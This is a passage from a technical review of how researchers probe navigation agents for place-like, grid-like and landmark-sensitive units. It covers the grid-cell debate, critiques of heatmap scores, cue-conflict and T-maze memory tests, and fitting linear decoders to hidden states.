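A further experiment used agents trained to predict both the faced wall and the quadrant, with the aim of raising both scores. On each score, these agents matched the better of the two single-task groups. They also navigated somewhat better than agents trained on either task alone, but neither difference was statistically significant with 10 agents per group ($p = 0.21$ and $p = 0.12$).

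### Grouping maps by shape

A score measures how orderly a map is, but not which places it highlights. To find common shapes, Liu and Borisyuk applied k-means clustering to the shortcut-maze heatmaps. This algorithm divides items into a chosen number $k$ of groups so that each item is close to its group's average. They pooled the maps from all agents and checkpoints and set $k = 12$.

The 12 average maps form six pairs, each a map and its approximate negative. Two pairs mark the corridor, and one marks the corridor together with its permanent entrance. Two pairs mark the corner with the goal, and one looks like an edge detector. The pair with the clearest goal corner is most frequent at the start and becomes rarer with training, while the pair that includes the corridor entrance becomes more common. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that a marker for the goal helps most while the agent is still learning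 where the goal is, and that the entrance matters more once it knows the routes.

The maps come in opposite pairs because the next layer can multiply a unit's activity by a positive or a negative weight, which makes a map and its negative equally useful. Random initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, which would explain why the two versions occur about equally often. The squared distance between two standardised maps with correlation $r$ is $1800(1 - r)$, which is largest for exact opposites, so k-means separates them. Flipping the sign of some maps before clustering would merge each pair and leave six groups.

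K-means produces 12 groups from any sufficiently varied data, whether or not the units fall into natural types. Liu and Borisyuk found similar groups when they ran it repeatedly, which shows that the algorithm is stable on these maps but not that new agents would produce the same groups. Every cluster contained maps ranging from smooth to very noisy, and the average of a cluster looks much cleaner than most of its members. Liu and Borisyuk propose that the network could combine many noisy units to pass on a clear signal. That is plausible, but an average over units from different agents can't demonstrate it, because no single network contains all of them.

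The method works well for exploration. It flagged the corridor entrance as worth examining, which few people would have spotted by looking through thousands of noisy maps.

### Task, actions and tuning

Whether place-like units appear depends on more than the need to find a goal. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) trained agents on two tasks in a simulated square room. In the guidance task, the goal is an unmarked spot that never moves, and coloured walls serve as landmarks. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marks the goal, and the cylinder and goal move to a new place every 10 trials.

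They also varied the actions. With allocentric actions, which are defined relative to the room, the agent moves or turns to face one of six fixed compass directions. With egocentric actions, which are defined relative to the agent's body, it goes forward or turns 60 degrees left or right.

The network has no recurrent layer, so these results provide no evidence about memory. Without memory, a unit's activity depends only on the current view, so the researchers could measure it with the agent at every point of a 25 by 25 grid, facing each of six directions. This avoids uneven coverage. The method doesn't work for a recurrent agent, because its activity at a given spot also depends on how it got there.

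Vijayabaskaran and Cheng set a fairly strict standard for a place cell. The unit's activity had to exceed 15% of its peak in less than half of the arena, and the centre of its field had to stay in the same place, to within 5% of the arena's size, whichever way the agent faced. An egocentric vector cell responds to something at a fixed distance and direction from the agent.

In the guidance task, agents with allocentric actions developed place-like units whose fields clustered around the goal. Agents with egocentric actions learned the task about as quickly and almost as well, but developed no place-like units. Egocentric vector cells made up most of the spatial units in agents trained on the aiming task with egocentric actions, and were far rarer in agents with allocentric actions.

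A likely reason is that the final layer has to select actions, and only some kinds of action depend on the agent's heading. If the right action is "go north", it stays right whichever way the agent faces, so the network benefits from treating different views of one place alike. A unit that ignores heading is less helpful when the agent has to choose actions like "turn left", because the right turn changes with heading.

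This matters for the agents of Liu and Borisyuk, which search for a fixed goal with egocentric actions. The same combination produced no place-like units in Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's network. Either memory or Liu and Borisyuk's looser standard for calling a unit place-like could explain the difference. Liu and Borisyuk average over all headings, so a unit that responds only when the agent faces east in one corner still produces a clear spot on the map. Separate heatmaps for a few ranges of heading would show which units are comparable to place cells, provided the agent visits each place from several directions.

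Place-like units accompanied better generalisation. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng trained agents on the guidance task from 80% of the possible starting points and tested them from the rest. Agents with egocentric actions did worse, increasingly so in larger rooms. However, the number of place-like units depended on a training setting as well as on the task. It rose with the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off part of a layer during training, up to the highest rate at which learning remained stable.

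### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells are a harder test of what researchers can infer from tuned units. A blob on a heatmap has many possible causes, but grid cells fire in a lattice of equilateral triangles, a pattern so specific that finding it in an artificial network seemed to reveal what grid cells are for. The main candidate was path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

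Researchers usually identify these units with a *grid score*. They first compare the map with shifted copies of itself, which gives a second map, the autocorrelogram. They then rotate the autocorrelogram and correlate it with the original orientation. In one common version, with $r_\alpha$ for the correlation after a rotation of $\alpha$ degrees,

$$\text{grid score} = \min(r_{60}, r_{120}) - \max(r_{30}, r_{90}, r_{150})$$

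A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees but not after 30, so it scores high.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 100 units on path integration using supervised learning, with no reward or goal. The network received a simulated animal's speed and heading and was trained to output its two coordinates. Training also penalised high activity and large weights. Some units developed responses arranged in regular lattices, while others responded near walls or in bands. The wall-related units appeared first, as similar cells do in young rats. But the lattice varied with the shape of the arena. It was rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas grid cells in rats usually keep their triangular pattern even in a square box.

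DeepMind's grid-cell agent, also from 2018, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. One part of it, with an LSTM of 128 units, learned path integration by predicting the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells from velocity signals. Across 100 training runs, an average of 23% of units in a linear layer after this LSTM passed a grid-score threshold of 0.37. A second LSTM, trained by reward, received that layer's current activity and its activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. The complete agent navigated well in unfamiliar mazes and took shortcuts when doors opened.

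The lattices in this agent came from the part trained with position-related targets, so the agent is not evidence that reward leads to grid cells, although it is sometimes read that way. It does show that a policy can make good use of a grid code once one exists.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) made the strongest version of the claim in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They reported that recurrent networks trained to path-integrate develop hexagonal grids if their activity can't go below zero, and gave a mathematical theory of why.

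Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, had already disputed this reading of the research. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm and, most importantly, the target output. Most networks learned the task, with a position error below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few of these contained even one unit with a grid score above 0.8. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which favoured the earlier claims.

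Whether grids appeared depended on the training target. None appeared when the network had to output plain coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells with a simple Gaussian bump. Grids required a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and only certain versions of that target produced them. Earlier papers had described the target as a difference of two Gaussians, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a difference of softmaxes, which normalises the two parts. In one dense sweep over differences of Gaussians, only one of 1,086 runs outscored the softmax version, and it did poorly when repeated with two other random seeds.

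The reason lies in how patterns grow in a network. In the simplified theory, the targets act like connections between units, with excitation of strength $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$ and inhibition of strength $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. How strongly a wave of spatial frequency $k$ grows then depends on

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E \sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - \alpha_I \sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

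Without inhibition, the second term vanishes and the maximum is at $k = 0$, so activity is uniform and no pattern forms. With suitable inhibition, the maximum moves to some $k^* > 0$, and a pattern with spacing of about $2\pi/k^*$ can grow. The programmer's choice of target therefore largely determines the lattice.

The experiments support this. The grid spacing followed the width of the target bumps, so it was not a prediction about the brain. Most networks produced a single spacing, whereas a rat's grid cells form several groups, called modules, with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more realistic, with place cells of varied sizes and several fields each, the grids disappeared, although the networks tracked position just as well.

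Schaeffer and colleagues also cite an earlier critique by Sorscher's group, which found the hexagonal pattern of the DeepMind units indistinguishable from low-pass-filtered noise. Smoothing random maps gave much the same result. A grid score needs a smoothed-noise baseline for the same reason that mean local variance does. The score can also be high for a map with triangular symmetry and no repeating pattern, so Schaeffer and colleagues treat counts based on it as upper limits.

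*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the exchange that followed, which included a reply from Sorscher's side and two more rebuttals. One of these rebuttals, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), repeats that trained networks almost always path-integrate but almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers build it in by other means.

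Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for finely tuned parameters a fatal problem, since the brain could have those parameters. They are more troubled by the targets, because real place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than one with an inhibitory ring. Their priorities seem right, since the need for fine tuning weakens the claim that grids emerge naturally but doesn't rule out grids as a good solution.

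The review nevertheless gives an optimistic account of path integration itself. A code with one cell per place makes position easy to update, because the active cell and the latest step determine the next cell, but it needs many cells. Grid modules keep the simple update with fewer cells. On a line, 30 place cells can distinguish 30 positions. Arranging them in three repeating modules of 9, 10 and 11 cells raises this to 990, because the combination of active cells repeats only after $9 \times 10 \times 11$ steps.

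This only works if the cells in a module have shifted copies of one pattern, so checking whether the lattices line up across units is a better test than the grid score of a single unit. Some models that compress simulated place-cell activity, without path integration, fail this test. They produce convincing hexagons, but the orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models that combine path integration, a nonlinear code for position and biological limits on activity reproduce several aligned modules.

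Lattices can also arise in quite different circumstances. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks on non-spatial tasks, and took this as a sign that grid coding is effective in general. The result also makes a grid-like unit weaker evidence of path integration. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) found grid cells in networks trained with a more brain-like learning rule, even without velocity inputs.

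Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units without position targets. The network had to predict its next sensory observation from an incomplete current one and its own speed and rotation. It developed both grid-like and place-like units, which answers part of the objection by Schaeffer and colleagues. The inputs still carried spatial information, because the simulation gave nearby places similar observations.

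However, the number of grid-like units is sensitive to the scoring threshold, the random seed and the constraints on the network. The main network had 58 grid-like units (about 3%) with a grid-score threshold of 0.3, and 542 (26%) with a threshold of 0.1. Ten runs with different random seeds gave 30 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units hardly varied. The network also followed Dale's law, the rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Removing that constraint reduced the 58 grid-like units to 3. So grids no longer need a hand-made target, but they still depend on network features with no obvious connection to the task.

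Thousands of networks have tracked position accurately without any grid cells, which may be the most useful result for someone probing a navigation agent. An agent may still encode its position even if a search for spatially tuned units finds none. Finding tuned units doesn't show what the network was trained to do either, because several objectives can produce the same pattern and untrained networks can also contain tuned units. In rats, the evidence that grid cells serve path integration comes partly from experiments in which disrupting the cells impaired path integration.

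The best-tuned units may not be the most influential ones. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) trained an LSTM of 256 units to work out its position from noisy self-motion and occasional contact with walls. One version also had to recognise which of 100 rooms it was in. Its units had stable place fields that remapped from room to room. But the units with the strongest connections to the room-recognition output tended to be the least selective for place, so keeping only the units with the neatest heatmaps would have discarded many of them.

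## Testing for sensitivity to landmarks and cues

A unit that is active in one corner may respond to the corner itself or to a feature the agent can see from there. One way to find out is to remove that feature and record again. In the shortcut maze, the obvious candidate is the pink wall, and Liu and Borisyuk based a score on its presence and absence.

### The landmark sensitivity score

Liu and Borisyuk draw two heatmaps for each GRU unit, one from the 50 evaluation episodes with the shortcut closed and one from the 50 with it open. The unit's landmark sensitivity score is "the absolute difference of the two heatmaps". They note that the two maps look clearly distinct when the score is above about 20.

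An absolute difference between two grids of 900 values could mean several things, and the paper neither names a norm nor links to code. The numbers narrow it down, though. If each map has mean 0 and variance 1, as Liu and Borisyuk's heatmaps do, the average absolute difference per cell cannot exceed 2, which rules out an average. A plain sum over the cells would reach 20 when the maps differ by about 0.02 standard deviations per cell, and nobody could see that. The Euclidean distance fits:

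$$L = \sqrt{\sum_g \left(z_{\text{closed}}(g) - z_{\text{open}}(g)\right)^2} = \sqrt{1800\,(1 - r)}$$

Here $z$ is a standardised map and $r$ is the correlation between the two maps. Identical maps score 0, unrelated maps about 42 and exact opposites 60. A score of 20 corresponds to $r = 0.78$, so maps that look clearly distinct can still share most of their layout. The choice of norm remains an inference, and a replication would do better to report $r$, which doesn't depend on grid size.

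Standardising each map separately removes any change that affects the whole floor equally. For example, suppose a map has four cells, and one unit has activity 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in open episodes and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in closed ones. Its activity rises by 0.5 everywhere, but the standardised maps are identical, so the score is 0. Another unit has activity 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 in open episodes, and the same values in reverse order in closed ones. Its activity never varies by more than 0.01, yet it scores 3.3 out of 4.

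The heatmaps miss units that switch on when the agent sees pink and stay on for the rest of the episode. This is a serious gap, because such a unit would be a very good memory of the landmark. Liu and Borisyuk mention that one could instead compare a unit's average activity in open and closed episodes, but they preferred heatmaps because the difference is easy to see. Both are worth computing, since the average would catch the units that the heatmaps miss.

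Noise causes the opposite error. Two maps of a unit that varies at random have a correlation near 0, so the unit scores about 42, far above the threshold, without responding to the landmark at all. More generally, a unit's two maps will differ somewhat just because they come from different episodes. To correct for this, one can split the 50 starting positions into two halves and compare closed episodes from one half with open episodes from the other. Comparing closed with closed and open with open across the same split then shows how well the maps repeat when nothing has changed:

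$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{closed, open}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{closed, closed}}\; r_{\text{open, open}}}}$$

If all three correlations are 0.50, the score is 30, but the corrected correlation is 1, so there is no sign of a landmark effect. If the maps repeat almost perfectly, at 0.98, and the correlation between closed and open is 0.78, the score is only 20, but the corrected correlation of 0.80 indicates a real difference.

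### Sensitivity over the course of training

Average landmark sensitivity first falls and then rises. The early dip is clearest in agents trained at $p$ above 0.1 and shrinks as $p$ decreases, that is, as the pink wall is present in more of the training episodes. Agents trained at high $p$, which learn to take the shortcut sooner, later overtake the others in landmark sensitivity. By the time agents use the open shortcut in nearly 100% of episodes, their average score is above 20 whatever their $p$. Liu and Borisyuk expect agents trained at 0.1 and 0.2 to reach this point too, given more training.

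They explain the dip as competition between representations. Networks in this task first develop location codes at the expense of other information, but seeing the landmark frequently preserves its representation.

Noise could also explain the dip, which happens while the heatmaps are becoming smoother. If smoother maps are also more repeatable, the score has to fall, because less of the difference between the two maps is due to chance. For example, if the repeatable share of the variance in each map rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the landmark has no effect at any stage, the score drops from 30 to 13. Noise doesn't explain why the dip is smaller at low $p$, since the maps become smoother in much the same way at every $p$, so exposure may well have some effect there. But the dip itself is weak evidence that the network loses landmark information. Liu and Borisyuk could settle whether it does by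 applying the split-half correction to data they already have.

The open maze is unusual for an agent trained at $p = 0.1$, which may also explain some of the early differences between agents. Sight lines that normally stop at a pink wall pass through the gap, so the agent sees white instead of pink, at distances at least 50 units longer. Some of this agent's "landmark sensitivity" could therefore be a response to an unfamiliar view.

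### Use, exposure and the route

Liu and Borisyuk's main conclusion is that using a landmark in a navigation strategy matters more for representing it than seeing it often. They extend this to the two cities that inspired the maze, with Salt Lake City corresponding to $p = 0.1$ and Padua to $p = 0.8$. They predict that people from Salt Lake City will have better landmark knowledge than Paduans when both groups have little navigation experience, and the reverse when both have a lot. They suggest testing the prediction by splitting existing data by navigational skill.

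The agents' results don't really support the premise. Liu and Borisyuk acknowledge that the cue and the opening are coupled in their maze, and the coupling affects more than the colour the agent sees.

"Use" here means the share of open episodes (those without a landmark) in which the agent goes through the gap. An agent that heads for the gap when it detects long distances through the wall would score 100% on use even if it ignored pink.

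The agent's route also changes. An agent that never takes the shortcut follows much the same paths in open and closed episodes. An agent that always takes it goes to the gap in open episodes and to the permanent entrance in closed ones, so it faces different ways at many places on the floor. A unit that responds only to heading therefore has similar maps for the two conditions in the first agent and different maps in the second, and its landmark score rises with shortcut use even though it does not respond to the landmark. Parts of the floor that the agent visits in only one condition add to the difference, because the averaging formula fills empty cells from the nearest visits.

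The network must encode whether the wall is present in order to take different routes. But it could do this in a few units over a few steps, while the reported score averages over all 64 units and the entire floor. A high average can therefore be a result of the route rather than its cause.

Even if neither the route nor noise explains a change in the map, the change may not be a response to the cue. Lin and colleagues report that the place fields in their agent remap depending on the task, and closing the shortcut changes the task by turning a short trip into a long one.

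How informative the wall is also varies with $p$. Before looking, an agent that knows the odds is uncertain about the shortcut by

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.47 bits at $p = 0.1$, 0.72 at both 0.2 and 0.8, and 1 at 0.5. Liu and Borisyuk point out that agents trained at 0.2 resemble those trained at 0.5 or 0.8 more than those trained at 0.1, early dip included. Exposure doesn't group the agents this way, since the pink wall is present in 90% of episodes at 0.1, 80% at 0.2 and only 20% at 0.8. Uncertainty does. With so few values of $p$ this is only a hint, but it suggests a third explanation besides use and exposure.

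Some of this could be resolved without training new agents. Agents trained at $p = 0.1$ still take the long route in about half of the open episodes at the end of training, so comparing those episodes with closed ones would hold the route roughly constant. A better test would replay one prescribed long route in both versions of the maze. The long route is always available, so positions and headings would match exactly, and the inputs would differ only where sight lines hit the pink stretch or pass through the gap. Liu and Borisyuk did not run this comparison for the landmark score, but they found that landmark-sensitive units distinguish the two routes better than other units.

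Separating the effect of using a cue from the effect of seeing it requires training new agents. One group could train in a maze where wall colour signals whether the shortcut is open, and another in a maze where the colour is random. Pink would be equally common in both. If the response to pink depends on use, only the first group should develop a strong one. Liu and Borisyuk propose a different experiment, in which trained agents move to a new task that requires the landmark. If agents from high-$p$ mazes encode the landmark better, they should have an advantage on that task, but they might also have one because they are better navigators.

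### Changing only the colour

Even on a matched route, opening the shortcut changes both colour and distance. Two extra test conditions separate these changes. In one, the wall stays closed but turns white. In the other, the shortcut is open and the part of the outer wall behind the gap is pink, with every distance the same as in the ordinary open maze.

The table shows the activity of two imaginary units at the same point of a prescribed path.

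| Test condition | Occurs in training? | Unit that responds to pink | Unit that responds to the blocked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, pink wall | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Closed, white wall | No | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Open, nothing pink | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open, pink behind the gap | No | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The original comparison uses only the two conditions that occur in training, which cannot distinguish the units. Testing all four conditions shows which unit is which. Real units will often respond to both features or to a particular combination of them.

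The agent's behaviour in the new conditions is also evidence of which cues it uses. If it walks into the closed white wall, it has been relying on colour, whereas if it goes round, distance was enough to guide it. Colour and distance always agreed during training, so the reward did not favour using one over the other.

The feature an agent learns to follow in such a situation can be quite arbitrary. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, an agent preferred the gem. The study traced such preferences to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that the agent had learned to use to detect its goal. The training task did not determine which channel this would be. About 1 agent in 500 had learned to solve the task in an unusual way. These networks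 had no recurrent layer, but the same problem can arise in any agent trained with redundant cues. One agent's response to pink may not be typical, so the colour test needs agents trained from many random seeds.

A unit that passes the colour test may still not encode a landmark that the agent can navigate by. It could just signal that pink is in view, as some units in the agents studied by Dwivedi and colleagues respond when the target object is visible. To navigate by a landmark, the agent has to connect it with a place or a direction.

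### Moving the cue and setting it against self-motion

Moving a landmark tests whether a unit's spatial map is anchored to it. In the shortcut maze, an experimenter could slide the pink stretch 60 units along the long wall, keep everything closed, and replay the same path. If a unit is anchored to the landmark, its map should shift with it by six cells of the 30 by 30 grid. If it is anchored to the rest of the room, its map should stay the same. Each unit can be scored by finding the shift that gives the best correlation between its old and new maps, then dividing that shift by the distance the landmark moved. The score is 1 for the landmark-anchored unit and 0 for the room-anchored one.

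Rotating a cue is a classic test with animals, but in a simulation it can be uninformative. In one version of the water maze, a poster on the north wall is the only landmark in a square room, and the agent has no compass. If the experimenter moves the poster to the east wall before the episode begins, the agent receives exactly the observations it would receive if the whole room had turned. With a fresh hidden state, its maps must also turn by 90 degrees, and it will look for the south-east platform in the south-west corner. Any network would do the equivalent, so we can't learn from the result how this one works.

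The rotation becomes informative if it happens halfway through an episode, when the hidden state still reflects the old orientation. The cue and the agent's record of its own movement then disagree. In one dimension, the weight the agent gives to the cue is

$$w = \frac{\hat x - x_{\text{self}}}{x_{\text{cue}} - x_{\text{self}}}$$

where $\hat x$ is the position that the hidden state indicates, $x_{\text{self}}$ is where the agent should be according to its own movement, and $x_{\text{cue}}$ is where it should be according to the displaced cue. If these are 130, 100 and 140, then $w = 0.75$. Errors in self-motion accumulate with every step, so an agent that combines the two sensibly should give the cue more weight after a long walk than after a short one.

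Hawes and Nolan (2026) tested something close to this conflict in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. In their main task, the agent has to move along a straight track, stop in an unmarked reward zone and continue to the end. At each step it chooses between stop and go, and its speed varies at random. Its inputs are its current speed and three on-off signals, which indicate whether it is on the track, whether it is in the reward zone and whether it has just received a reward. On half the trials, the simulation withholds the reward-zone signal, so the agent has to work out where it is from its own movement.

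Agents trained with PPO learned to do both. They also stopped in the right place at speeds they had not encountered in training, so they were not simply counting time steps. Hawes and Nolan found that the recurrent activity formed a loop that followed the agent's location along the track. The loop appeared in the first two principal components, the two directions in which activity varies most, and looked much the same on cued and uncued trials.

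This similarity is unsurprising, because the cue comes on only inside the reward zone, and before that point the network receives the same kinds of input on both kinds of trial. To examine what happens once the cue is on, Hawes and Nolan held the first two components at values that correspond to a chosen place on the track, regardless of the agent's real location, and let the rest of the network continue to run.

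The agent didn't stop anywhere when the clamped values belonged to places far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they belonged to places at the zone or just before it. The cue signaling that the agent was in the reward zone made a difference only when the clamped location was close to the zone. So even though the cue was perfectly reliable whenever it was on, it did not trigger stopping unless the agent's internal location code also placed it near the zone.

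This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of heatmaps because it shows how the cue and the location code combine to produce an action. However, the setting is simple, and the cue is not a landmark that the agent can see from a distance and take a bearing on. Hawes and Nolan focus on one representative agent, although they checked results across 162 models of varying design.

Hawes and Nolan found that the sixth principal component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance in activity, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. A score based on how much activity changes would have ranked this component low. They also simplified the recurrent connections by keeping only the strongest patterns in the weight matrix. At unfamiliar speeds, these reduced networks still did well with the cue but much worse without it, so testing only with the cue present would have missed this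 drop in performance.

### Hiding the cue

So far the cue has mostly been in view when it mattered. A test of memory shows it once, hides it, and asks the agent to act on it later. The T-maze is the standard example, and under suitable conditions it guarantees that success requires memory. Suppose the correct choice is equally likely to be any of $K$ options and the view at the junction gives no hint. As Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, prove, an agent whose memory can take $M$ different values then chooses correctly with probability at most

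$$\min(1, M/K)$$

With two options and no memory ($M = 1$), that is one half. There is no such guarantee with the pink wall, because an agent in the shortcut maze can usually turn around and look again.

ALER is an agent that adds ten memory slots to a 256-unit LSTM. The LSTM takes only observations as input, and the slots affect only the policy's input, so measurements of the LSTM are directly relevant to ordinary recurrent agents. In the Endless T-Maze, the agent walks through a series of corridors. Each corridor begins with a new left-or-right cue, visible for one step, and ends at a junction where the agent must turn in the direction the cue indicated.

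Shchendrigin and colleagues trained the agent on corridors of 2 to 10 steps and then probed it in corridors of up to 50. They trained a separate linear classifier to recover the cue from the agent's activity at each of five points (the start, the end and three in between), and tested the classifiers on whole episodes held out from training. The classifiers recovered the current cue from the LSTM's hidden state with an accuracy of 1.00 at all five points, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy from the slots rose from 0.52 just before the agent stored the new cue to 0.99 just after, and stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 along the corridor.

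A classifier could recover the *previous* corridor's cue from the hidden state nearly as easily, with an accuracy of 0.98 at length 50, even though that cue is useless by the time the agent reaches a junction. Accuracy was 0.99 with the current cue held fixed, so a relationship between successive cues does not explain the result. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 0.48.

A simulation has very little noise, so even a tiny trace of an old input can be readable. If a trace shrinks by 10% per step, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, which may be enough for a classifier that rescales its inputs. The old cue is therefore a good control for the current one. If a classifier recovers both equally well, its success is weak evidence of which one the agent relies on.

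Shchendrigin and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the current and previous cues in corridors of length 20, then applied them unchanged at length 50. The classifier for the current cue still reached 0.95, but the one for the previous cue fell to 0.52. The network therefore keeps the current cue in a stable format, while its trace of the previous cue changes over time. A policy that has to act after an unpredictable delay needs a stable format, so testing a classifier at delays it was not trained on is an easy way to look for information the policy could use.

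It still doesn't prove use. When Shchendrigin and colleagues cut the slots off from the policy, success in 20 corridors of length 50 fell from 0.72 to 0.48, although the hidden state that remained held the current cue in perfectly readable form. (The policy had learned to work with a mixture of the two, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.)

An ordinary T-maze has another ambiguity, like the one with the pink wall. A left cue always means a left turn, so a classifier that seems to detect a remembered cue may be detecting an intended turn. ALER breaks this link with "runes", signals along the corridor that change the rule. After an Invert rune, for instance, the agent has to turn the opposite way. In the hardest combination of runes, the classifier recovered the original cue from the LSTM with an accuracy of 0.98 but the required turn with only 0.70, so the hidden state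 contained the cue itself and not merely a plan to turn.

The delay also affects behaviour. An agent with only an LSTM, trained on ten corridors of length 10, succeeded in fewer than half of its episodes at length 20 and in none at length 30. It is therefore not very meaningful to report that an agent "remembers the cue" without giving the delay.

### When the cue is stored outside the memory

All of this assumes that an agent that acts on a hidden cue must store that cue internally. The agent may instead store the information in its environment by behaving differently after different cues.

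Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) found this in a baseline agent in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*. The agent sees an object, such as a key, in a start room and has to choose the matching object at the far end of a corridor. Its network is a transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state and instead attends to a window of recent inputs. They first trained it on small mazes with a window of 64 inputs, then on larger mazes with a window of only 5. The object had left the window well before the agent reached the end of the corridor.

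The agent still solved the task, by waiting for a different number of steps after each object. The network receives a code for the current time, so the time of arrival at the end of the corridor indicated which object the agent had seen. When Strauss and colleagues removed the time code and cut the window to 3, the agent instead turned to the right and back every two steps as it walked, depending on the object, so that its last few views always indicated which object it had seen.

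This was a side observation in a short paper on another topic, supported by videos and three seeds, and the tiny window put the agent under unusual pressure. How much carries over to recurrent agents depends on the trick. Timing works only if the agent has a clock. Some recurrent agents receive the time step as an input, but one without it would have to count steps in its hidden state, which is again internal memory. The zigzag requires only that the agent can see and move, so a recurrent agent could learn it just as well.

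A recurrent agent has less need to refresh a cue through movement, since its hidden state can in principle hold the cue indefinitely, but it may not learn to do so in training. Some of the water-maze agents collected only 16 time steps between updates. If error signals reach no further back than that, learning to hold a cue for 50 steps is difficult. Repeating a movement that refreshes the cue every few steps could be easier to learn.

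In the shortcut maze, an agent that sees the pink wall turns towards the permanent entrance, and from then on its heading indicates that the shortcut is closed. If its hidden state encodes heading, a classifier can recover "closed" long after the wall has left the agent's view, so the network will appear to remember the landmark even if it doesn't.

To check whether the agent keeps track of a cue through its movements rather than its hidden state, one can first try to predict the cue from position, heading and elapsed time alone. If these give an accuracy of 0.95, an accuracy of 0.97 from the hidden state is not evidence of an internal memory. A more decisive check is to show the agent one of the two cues, then force it along the same path at the same pace whichever cue it saw. If the cue can still be decoded from the hidden state, it must be stored there. If the cue can no longer be decoded,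 and the agent starts to choose at random once it regains control at the junction, the memory was probably in its movements.

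## Decoding position and maps from the whole hidden state

A decoder is a model trained to predict a variable, such as the agent's position, from all the units at once. It can use information that units carry only in combination, which heatmaps and landmark scores miss because they are computed one unit at a time. The classifiers that recovered cues in the T-maze were decoders, and the same method can recover positions and whole floor plans.

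A network with two units is enough to show why this helps. Let $x$ be the agent's position along a corridor and $d$ something unrelated to it, such as hunger, with a standard deviation three times as large. The units' activities are

$$h_1 = x + d, \qquad h_2 = d$$

The first unit's correlation with position is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and the second's is 0. On a heatmap, the first would look noisy and the second blank. But $h_1 - h_2$ equals $x$ exactly, so a decoder that receives both units recovers the position without error. It needs the second unit to do this, even though that unit alone carries no information about position.

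### Fitting a decoder

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent's weights, so that fitting the decoder can't change the hidden state.
2. Run the agent and store each hidden state together with the true value of the variable, which the simulator provides.
3. Fit the decoder on some of the episodes.
4. Test it on the others.

Each episode should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because neighbouring time steps have similar hidden states and similar positions. If both sets contain steps from the same episode, the decoder can do well by finding the nearest training example. *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025) split a single episode at random and got low errors even for the agent's position 1,000 steps into the future, which the agent could hardly have known. Testing in new environments is better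 still. A decoder tested in a familiar house may have learned the floor plan itself, and then it only needs the hidden state to indicate which house the agent is in.

Berg's decoder is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It predicts the position $y_t$ as $A h_t + b$, where $A$ and $b$ minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - A h_t - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

If the activities and positions have mean zero, the offset $b$ disappears and the solution is

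$$A^\top = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top Y$$

with one row of $H$ and $Y$ for each time step. For 512 units and two coordinates, $A$ contains 1,024 weights.

The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the decoder from relying on units that hardly vary. Suppose the agent is at −10, 0 and 10 at three time steps, and a unit's activity is −1, 0 and 1. A decoder that uses only this unit gives it a weight of 10 without the penalty and 6.7 with $\alpha = 1$. With thousands of time steps, the same penalty would barely change this weight. If the activity is instead −0.001, 0 and 0.001, the weight without the penalty is 10,000, so even slight noise in the activity would cause large errors in the predicted position. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight drops to 0.02, and the decoder in effect ignores the unit.

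Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting makes faint signals count as much as strong ones. This is reasonable for testing whether the information is present at all, but less so for testing whether the policy could use it.

Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees instead. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of thresholds to the units' values. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees can pick up thresholds and combinations that a linear decoder misses. They also respond to very faint signals, because they depend only on the order of a unit's values, not their size.

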